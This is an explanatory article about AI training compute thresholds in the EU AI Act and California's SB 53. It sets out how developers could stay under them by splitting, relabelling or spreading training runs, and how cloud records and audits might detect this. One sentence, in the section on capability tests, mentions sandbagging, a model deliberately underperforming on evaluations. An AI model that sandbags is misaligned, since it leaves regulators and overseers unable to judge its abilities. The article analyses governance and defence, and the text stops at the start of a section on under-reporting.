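# Lennart Heim, GovAI and others on gaming and circumventing training compute thresholds

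## What training compute is and which laws set a limit on it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A training compute threshold is the amount above which a law or rule applies to the model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), and a California law, SB 53, sets one at 10^26. A US executive order also used 10^26 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Lawmakers chose these figures to identify, before any testing, the models most likely to be highly capable. Because the duties apply only above the threshold, a developer has a reason to stay below it, and researchers disagree about how easily a developer could do that while building an equally capable model.

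Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended these thresholds at length in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Both then worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), an AI policy research organisation in Oxford, and Koessler also belonged to the European New School of Digital Studies in Frankfurt (Oder). Heim later joined Alexander Erben, Max Negele and Jaime Sevilla in writing a more technical work with the same main title (2025). The European Commission's Joint Research Centre published it as outside advice on the AI Act, not as the Commission's own position.

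### How a model is trained

An AI model covered by these laws consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, which defines how to combine those numbers with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. A computer runs the model on a piece of data, measures the error in the output and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this across an enormous body of data. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

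Developers usually train a model in stages. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns general knowledge from a broad body of data. All later training is called post-training. It can include fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and the developer uses their judgements to adjust the parameters again. Post-training has typically needed much less computation than pre-training, but it can improve a model a great deal.

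After training, every answer a model produces takes further computation, called inference compute. One answer takes very little, but over the life of a model with hundreds of millions of users, the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, points out. The thresholds in the AI Act and SB 53 concern training, so the compute used to answer users does not count towards them.

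### Operations and speed

Training compute is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as the multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP, measures how fast a chip works. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, and chip performance would then be the car's speed. A training compute threshold treats a modest cluster of chips running for a year the same as a much faster one running for a month if both perform the same number of operations.

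Some rules do concern speed. Heim and Koessler note that the US executive order also required anyone who possessed a computing cluster capable of more than a set number of operations per second to report it, whatever they used it for.

Lawmakers chose total training compute because it is somewhat related to what a model can do. Researchers have repeatedly found that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern they call a scaling law. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs reached lower error. Training compute is less closely linked to practical abilities. Early models in the development of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores then jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing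 scoring rather than from the models. Either way, compute predicts a model's general level better than any one skill.

Training compute also has the practical advantage that developers can estimate it before training starts, when they cannot yet test the model's abilities.

### Two ways to calculate it

The parameter-based estimate starts from the design of the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

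The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter, which takes about four more, for a total of six operations per parameter per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, this gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared this with a more detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts and got 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

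For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters that activates 40 billion per token therefore has a tenth of the estimated training compute of a model that uses all 400 billion on the same data.

The hardware-based estimate ignores the design and starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

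Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. An NVIDIA A100 chip has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format, so at full speed it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Real training runs never reach this total, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for the result of an earlier calculation. Erben and colleagues give a typical utilisation range of 20% to 60% for language models. At 40%, an A100 performs about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week, and a developer would need about 10,000 of them for about thirteen weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP.

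Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak speed of nearly 10^15 FLOP per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in about 67 days.

The parameter-based estimate depends on the size of the model and of its training data, which developers often keep secret. To make the hardware-based estimate, a regulator needs to know which chips were used and for how many hours, and a cloud company that rents out the chips could confirm some of this. The two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two.

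### The legal thresholds

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes it as the first working example of a compute threshold. Companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the federal government. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These federal requirements ended when President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

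The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model whose cumulative training compute exceeds this amount is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk. Article 52, as worded in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

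A provider whose model is above 10^25 may contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities do not present such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer who stays below the threshold in Europe therefore avoids the automatic presumption and the duty to notify that comes with it, but may still face the other obligations for models with systemic risk.

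These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). By November 2026 it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent safety incidents, as Uuk reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

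The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", but the threshold is still 10^25 in the later text of Article 51 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The same article lets the Commission amend the threshold when technical developments, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make that necessary. LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that a review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) found in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Part of the dispute is whether to raise the threshold to 10^26.

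Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a compute threshold, but signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained on broad data with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Including integer operations closes a small loophole, since a developer cannot avoid the count by changing the type of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. The two laws also differ somewhat in the stages of training that they count.

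Most of the duties in SB 53 fall on large frontier developers. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), they must publish a safety framework and update it every year, report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and protect whistleblowers. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a lighter transparency report for frontier developers that make less than $500 million. The state's attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties.

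SB 53 uses the 10^26 figure in its definition of a frontier model, so a model below it is exempt from the duties for frontier models, however capable it is. In the bill text that AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

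California's threshold is ten times the EU's. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the EU threshold, but well under half of California's. Training compute for notable models grew about four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At fourfold growth, the largest training runs would take around twenty months to go from the EU threshold to California's.

### Three ways to end up under a limit

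Heim and Koessler call training compute relatively robust to circumvention because, for a given architecture and training algorithm, a developer who uses less of it will generally get a less capable, and so less risky, model. This argument assumes that the training method doesn't change. The safeguard also works only if the official count includes all the computation that made the model capable and the developer reports it truthfully. If any of these conditions fails, a capable model can stay below a limit.

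The definition of training compute may exclude some computation. For example, developers use a lot of compute on trial runs and abandoned versions, and Erben and colleagues recommend leaving these out because they do not directly set the parameters of the finished model. A developer who moves work from a counted activity to an uncounted one lowers the official total without breaking any rule. How much this matters depends on how much the uncounted work adds to the finished model, and a regulator can respond by changing the definition.

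A developer may instead split or misreport training that does count. It could present one large run as several smaller ones, understate the hours or the number of chips, or never declare the run. Regulators with a good definition can still fail to detect this. The European system has this weakness. In November 2026, three civil society groups, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. Their letter, which Uuk summarises, asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about matters such as compute use.

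Finally, the model may have needed less training compute. Better data, a better architecture or a better training method can produce the same capability with fewer operations, so the developer can report every operation honestly and still stay under the limit. Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual technical progress rather than active circumvention, which fairly describes the developer's conduct. But a capable model still falls below the threshold, and a stricter audit would not change that. The regulator would have to lower the threshold or test something other than training compute.

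## Heim and colleagues' case for a definition that can be measured and checked

Heim and Koessler call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because it is linked to risk only through prediction error and capability, and none of these links is exact. They still argue for using it because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before it can examine them, and to do that it needs a number that is cheap to obtain, is available early and can be checked by outsiders.

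Training compute meets all three requirements. It is easy to calculate, and developers know the approximate total in advance because they have to plan any training run that uses tens of thousands of chips. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's architecture or training data. Using more compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler assumed a fairly optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an NVIDIA H100 chip, which put a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at about $70 million. A threshold at that level mostly spares universities and small companies.

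Because the measure is crude, Heim and Koessler would attach only modest consequences to it. A model that crosses the threshold would come to the regulator's attention, and its developer would have to test it and assess its risks. The safeguards required would depend on the results. Some precautions, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, could start at the threshold, as long as the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a similar filter. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks they create, although user numbers are only a rough guide to the harm a platform does.

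*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece in the AI news publication Transformer, adds that without some filter, regulators would have to require dangerous-capability tests for every new model. These tests are slow and expensive. The largest companies could afford them more easily than startups, and most of the tests would be wasted on models nobody expects to be dangerous.

### Capability tests and effective compute

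Tests of what a model can do are closer to what regulators care about, but Heim and Koessler think developers could game them more easily than training compute. A developer can train a model to do badly on a test while keeping the underlying ability, or choose tests on which the model looks harmless. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. Cutting training compute, by contrast, reduces the model's capability as long as the training method stays the same.

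Capability tests have other weaknesses as a first filter. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answers, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. Developers cannot run the tests until they have at least partly trained the model. To verify the results, an outside body needs access to the model and may have to repeat the tests.

Heim and Koessler also considered effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in method. Suppose a developer finds a technique that gives the same performance with a quarter of the operations. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP using this technique would have an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against the older method. In principle, using effective compute would keep a fixed threshold from letting through more and more capable models as methods improve.

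It is difficult to decide what "the same performance" means. If regulators define it as equal prediction error, effective compute is fairly easy to measure but indicates risk little better than plain training compute does. If they define it by scores on capability tests, effective compute has the same weaknesses as those tests. They would also have to decide whether to measure performance before or after fine-tuning, and which prompting techniques to allow. Checking the figure could require a company to reveal how much its algorithms have improved, which is commercially sensitive. Heim and Koessler thought the measure promising and suitable for companies' internal safety policies, but recommended against using it in regulation for now.

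Their provisional ratings show the trade-off:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Available before training | Ease of outside verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |

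These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements.

AI companies have recently debated a limit based on prediction error, which researchers call loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Heim and Koessler's definition of training compute had a similar gap.

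### Why Heim and Koessler counted only pre-training

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count pre-training compute and nothing else. They gave three reasons:

- Scaling laws describe how performance changes with pre-training compute. Researchers had no comparable evidence for a total that included later stages.
- Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was about 14%, so including it would barely change the total.
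- Developers fine-tune the same model many times, and so do the companies that build products on it. Recalculating the total and repeating the tests for every version would be a heavy burden, and many more companies would fall under the rules.

Heim and colleagues knew that post-training could matter far more than its share of the compute suggests. They cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They proposed accounting for this when setting the threshold. A regulator would look at finished products such as ChatGPT rather than the pre-trained model alone, and could allow a further margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements.

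The argument from size soon weakened. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. Erben and colleagues say they probably wouldn't have anticipated this shift if they had done their analysis a year earlier. If a developer used 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and divided its compute as DeepSeek did, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^25, and the model would exceed the EU threshold only if post-training counted. Counting only pre-training would also reward developers for moving work into later stages. The third reason remains stronger, since companies that adapt someone else's model still cannot easily recalculate its total compute each time.

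### The 2025 rules

Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla took a broader view in their report for the EU's Joint Research Centre. Their rule R1 counts, by default, all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters, whatever the stage of training. The report includes a note that not every author endorses every claim in it, so it doesn't prove that Heim himself had dropped the 2024 position.

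For unclear cases, Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state.

The second question matters a great deal for models that learn from their own output. AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through continuations and then used the result as a training example. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the result took only about 10^11. A definition limited to parameter updates would have left out more than 99% of the computation. Under R1 the search counts, because the positions it produced were useful mainly to the version of the model that generated them. Language models trained by reinforcement learning also learn from their own answers, and the report says to count such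 training loops too.

Some techniques use so little compute that counting them makes no practical difference. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Tülu 405B model, which is based on Llama 3.1 405B, using direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about one part in 80,000 of the original training compute. The method raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

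Rule R3 exempts such small items from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of total training compute. The developer only has to certify that they stay below that share. The regulator can still ask for any technique to be counted if it is concerned about the risk. Erben and colleagues chose 20% because their two ways of estimating compute typically differ by about that much even after averaging, so any precision gained from more detailed tracking would be smaller than the error in the estimates.

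The allowance can still decide whether a model falls under the law. Suppose a developer tracks 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP and leaves another 0.2 × 10^25 untracked. The real total of 1.1 × 10^25 is above the EU threshold, but R3 permits the omission because the untracked part is about 18% of that total. The model then crosses the threshold unnoticed unless the regulator asks. The report's rule R2 requires a second estimate based on hardware records, which might reveal the difference. A developer could exceed the threshold by at most 25% this way, since a tracked total just under 10^25 could accompany a true total just under 1.25 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues consider errors of this size tolerable because regulators set thresholds a factor of ten apart. That is reasonable for a rough filter, but a developer that plans its run around the threshold would know exactly how much compute it could leave untracked.

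### Experiments and synthetic data

R1 excludes experimental compute, such as that used to train smaller models to compare designs and predict how well each will scale up. Erben and colleagues treat what the developer learns from these experiments as a contribution to the field as a whole, like earlier research, whose compute is not counted toward a model's total either.

They also exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data, meaning training data produced by another AI model. A developer can use the same dataset to train any number of models, so the compute used to generate it can't be assigned to any one of them. It is also hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model wrote it. If the rule counted the compute behind data that a company generated itself but not data that it bought, two companies could train the same model and report different totals.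 They do count the compute used to train on synthetic data and the compute used to generate data that depends on the model's current state, such as AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

This exclusion conflicts with the EU AI Act. Recital 111, part of the explanatory text that accompanies the law, defines cumulative compute as the computation used across activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their advice has to be read alongside this wording.

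The Commission published its own guidelines on the obligations of model providers in July 2025. The pool of outside experts that produced the report had given input on the guidelines, but the report is not part of them. A provider that left out synthetic data because Erben and colleagues recommend doing so would therefore be taking a legal risk.

California's SB 53 defines total training compute by stage, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. The definition does not mention synthetic data or experiments.

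| Computation | Heim and Koessler's 2024 proposal | Rule R1 (2025) | EU Recital 111 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Left out | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Generating reusable synthetic data | Left out | Left out | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Experiments and abandoned versions | Left out | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

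The EU wording doesn't fully settle whether experiments count toward training compute. A company runs them to make its next model more capable, so a regulator could call them activities intended to enhance capabilities. But the recital's three examples all contribute directly to a particular model, and experiments do not.

### The case for counting all development compute

Leaving out experiments matters because they seem to use a great deal of compute. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' total spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models. Those runs made up 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest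 of the money went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that were never released.

At OpenAI's proportions, a final run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would involve more than 8 × 10^25 FLOP of other work. This overstates the difference, because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than operations, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. If a dollar spent on experiments and other research bought half as many operations as a dollar spent on the final run, the other work would still exceed 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai also have wide margins of error, but only a very large error would make the final run the main part of the total.

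The excluded work also helps explain why a final run can be small. Developers use experiments to find the designs, data mixtures and training methods that give more capability per operation, so a company can use a lot of compute on research and then train a strong model with much less. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, so they would fall below a 10^26 threshold that counted only training. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that this figure includes post-training.

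A narrow definition also gives companies a reason to relabel compute as research. R1 offers some protection because it counts any run whose parameters end up in the released model, so a developer cannot call a large run an experiment and then release the result without counting it. But a developer can shift work into generating reusable data or searching for a better training method, and the definition excludes that compute. Erben and colleagues themselves warn that any definition encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

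Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload on their chips, including who ran it, on which hardware and for how long. Each company would sort the workloads into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't. Experiments, data generation and the training of more capable models would count as improving capabilities. The company would publish each group's share, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

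Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by limiting the share of compute that goes to capabilities work. They don't propose a new threshold for individual models, but their argument for a complete record applies to thresholds too. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on the inputs to AI research needs verified accounts of a company's compute, because otherwise the company can do the restricted work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

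### The reply

The main objection to counting experiments is that a threshold applies to a single model, while one set of trial runs may influence several, including some that the company hasn't designed yet. There is no obvious way to divide the compute among them. Assigning all of it to the next model would be arbitrary, and assigning all of it to every later model would count the same operations many times.

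Total development compute may also predict capability less well than training compute does. Scaling laws relate performance to training compute, and nobody has established a similar law for experiments. A company that wasted half its research compute would report a higher total than a more careful competitor with an equally capable model. Denain and Wu point out that a company that learns from the leaders which methods work could reproduce their results with a fraction of the original compute, so its development total would be low even though its model was just as capable. Their data don't settle how common this is, since MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits the idea and Z.ai's share doesn't.

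A rule that counts everything also leaves room for disputes over labels, unless it covers all of a company's work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, note that treating all work by AI companies as capabilities work would be simple and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety research and serving customers, and they accept that its boundaries will be fuzzy. Dean and Larsen also say a crisp definition is hard to give. They don't think their basic method could withstand companies determined to cheat, but they believe additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6%.

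These objections are strong against adding experiments to a model's total, but much weaker against recording them for the whole company. A broader total would also need a different threshold. The EU probably chose 10^25 to capture the most advanced models of the time, and the compute estimates for those models covered their training runs. If the law counted all development compute but kept the same threshold, the effect on a company that divides its compute as OpenAI does would be close to lowering the present threshold to 10^24. Company-wide records would avoid this problem because they could be kept alongside the thresholds for individual models. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including these records in the safety frameworks that SB 53 already requires.

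## Splitting and under-reporting training runs, and how to detect both

A definition of training compute also has to specify which training runs belong to the same model. Otherwise a developer can stop just below the threshold and then train the model further as a supposedly separate project. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) describe this as a potential loophole and recommend adding a rule to close it.

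### Heavy fine-tuning of a model below the threshold

Suppose a developer has trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wants a better one. Training a new model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would exceed a threshold of 10^26. The developer could instead fine-tune its existing model on general data with another 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is the same, but if the law counts the two stages separately, each is below the threshold.

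The US executive order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have counted it only if the model had already passed 10^26 FLOP, so it would not have covered this developer. The EU AI Act and SB 53 both include fine-tuning, which formally closes the loophole. However, Pistillo and Villalobos find it unclear whether the AI Act means all fine-tuning or only fine-tuning above some minimum.

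Pistillo and Villalobos would not count all the compute used for fine-tuning. Like Heim and Koessler, they thought it impractical to track every fine-tuned version of a model. When they wrote, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. To separate ordinary fine-tuning from retraining under another name, they looked for the smallest increase in compute that measurably improves a model's general ability.

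They used the scaling law from the *Chinchilla* paper, a 2022 study of how language models improve with size and data. In their version of it, a model's error on unseen text is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.15. The measured error varies by about 1% by chance, so only a drop of about 2% is clearly a real improvement. To multiply the error by 0.98, a developer has to multiply the compute by

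0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. Under their rule, fine-tuning counts towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, whether the developer does it in one round or several. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the rule gives these results:

| Original training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning as a share of original | Real total | Counted total | Over the threshold? |
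|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 13% | 1.02 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| 9 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 16% | 1.04 × 10^26 | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 9.9 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 14% | 1.13 × 10^26 | 9.9 × 10^25 | No |

The rule does not cover the last model, even though it took more compute than the one above it, because the rule depends on a share rather than the total. But the error is small, since a developer can gain at most 15% this way, and only if the original model took at least 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

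A more serious weakness is that the 15% comes from a law about pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved a model's results with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute. Their rule would catch a developer that disguises a large training run as fine-tuning, but not one that has found a very efficient way to fine-tune.

### Models built from other models

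A developer can also train several models separately and then join them. Erben and colleagues count the compute differently depending on how the developer does this:

- In an ensemble, the models stay separate and a program sends each question to the most suitable one, or picks the best of their answers. Their compute is not added together, because no parameters change.
- In merging, the developer combines the parameters of several models into one new set. The compute is added together, but a shared starting model counts only once. If three specialised versions of a 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP model each took another 0.2 × 10^25, the merged model counts as 1.2 × 10^25.
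- If the developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of existing models, only the component with the most compute counts. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each therefore make one model of 10^25, not 10^26.

Erben and colleagues justify the rule for mixture-of-experts models by comparing them to ensembles. They argue that joining existing models mostly uses abilities those models already have, so adding up their compute would overstate what the result can do. They admit that a developer could use the rule to hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. They had no evidence that this would become common or save compute, but they say regulators may have to switch to the full sum if developers exploit the rule.

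Under this rule, a developer could combine ten models of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP each into one that stays below the EU threshold, although training the parts took 9 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If the developer instead merged the same models by averaging their parameters, the count would be far above the threshold unless they shared most of their training. A developer could therefore choose how to join models partly to keep the count low. Further training of the combined model would still count under rule R1, which limits the benefit if the parts need a lot of training together before they work well.

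### Training spread over several providers or sites

Splitting one run between data centres doesn't change its legal total, since neither the AI Act nor SB 53 limits the count to a single site. But it makes the total harder for anyone except the developer to see. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, the policy writer Dean Ball made this argument in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was particularly concerned with rules that require data centres to identify customers who use a lot of compute. Such a rule needs its own threshold, and a developer who knows the figure can split a run so that the compute used at each data centre stays below it.

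Ball was unsure whether this would work. During training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model's parameters, which is much slower between distant sites than inside one building. He did not know whether a developer could split a run between data centres owned by different companies or between different types of chip, but he expected progress because large companies, startups and universities want to pool chips at different sites for ordinary commercial and scientific reasons.

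Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about catching such developers. They borrow the term "structuring" from finance, where it means breaking a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules. A developer might split a training run into pieces and run them one after another or at the same time in different places, or might disguise training as another kind of work.

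Their method relies on records that cloud companies could keep. It builds on *Governing Through the Cloud* by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues (2024), which proposes that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. These companies already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, and monitor network traffic and energy use.

The method has two steps. The cloud company first checks each job's total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the connections between its machines. It classes the job as training if all three are high, and as possible training if only one or two are. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit for total operations at about 10^24, so that the check also picks up pieces of a larger run.

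In the second step, a program collects all of a customer's possible training jobs, including those at other cloud companies, and adds up the jobs that ran one after another, as well as simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. An inspector examines the jobs more closely if their combined total exceeds the legal threshold, or if their combined speed is high enough to train a leading model within about three years. A developer that took longer would probably finish with an outdated model. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread evenly over three years would need about 10^18 FLOP per second, or roughly 2,700 H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

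Disguising a training job is of limited use against this method, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the operations that training needs. The method does produce more false alarms, which Seferis and Fist accept because only a few companies can afford such large jobs.

Seferis and Fist support their conclusion with reasoning, without an experiment, and it depends on conditions that don't yet hold. Cloud companies would have to share reports with each other or a central body, across countries with different laws. The program also groups jobs by customer, so it could miss a run divided between several companies with the same hidden owner. Seferis and Fist concede that it would also miss a run whose parts exchange almost no data during training. Experiments with small models have already reduced communication about 500-fold, but they think even a 1,000-fold reduction would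 leave visible traffic at the scale of leading models. Researchers have, however, trained the components of small mixture-of-experts models with almost no communication between them. Erben and colleagues count only the largest component of this kind of model.

### What small, hidden sites could achieve

A developer might avoid cloud companies by buying its own chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, used a simulation to estimate how large a training run this would allow. He assumed that regulators required registration of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, the strictest limit he found in any proposal. In the simulation, the developer spreads the training over many smaller sites, connects them through ordinary internet lines and trains for up to two years.

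Rahman concludes that such a developer could pass every existing threshold. His results also show how much the arrangement wastes:

| Useful work, measured as compute in a single cluster | Number of sites | Cost of hardware | Compute for an equally good model trained efficiently in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
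| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The slow connections waste many of the operations, so the chips would have to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to do the work in the first row. The small sites also have too little memory for a model of the best size, so the developer has to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient. The last column accounts for both problems.

These figures make evasion look less attractive than the headline costs do. In the first row, the developer could have trained an equally good model openly in one cluster and stayed below the EU threshold. In the last row, despite using $3.8 billion of hardware, the developer could have done the same and stayed below California's threshold. A developer would need something like the middle row to get a model that would have crossed the EU threshold if trained efficiently. Rahman thinks the last column is too pessimistic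 for models only moderately smaller than the ideal, which companies often prefer because they are cheaper to run. That could matter in the first row, but the model in the last row is far smaller than the ideal and gets about 51 times the ideal amount of training data for its size.

The simulation also goes well beyond what anyone has done. The largest published run using this family of techniques took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the EU threshold. Better techniques could reduce the losses.

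Rahman thinks limiting internet speeds would burden everyone else too much, and he doubts that monitoring internet traffic would work. He prefers a register of AI chips, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. These measures work better when a developer spreads out a run, because it has to buy more chips and employ more people. He would also require registration of any cluster with more memory than 16 H100 chips, even if it is no faster than those chips. In his simulation, this rule raised the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP by about half, and the developer needed roughly five times as many sites for the same quality.

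### Under-reporting and the two estimates

A developer may not need to hide chips if nobody checks the figure it reports. Rule R2 in the report by Erben and colleagues requires developers to report both a parameter-based and a hardware-based estimate. The official figure is the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product.

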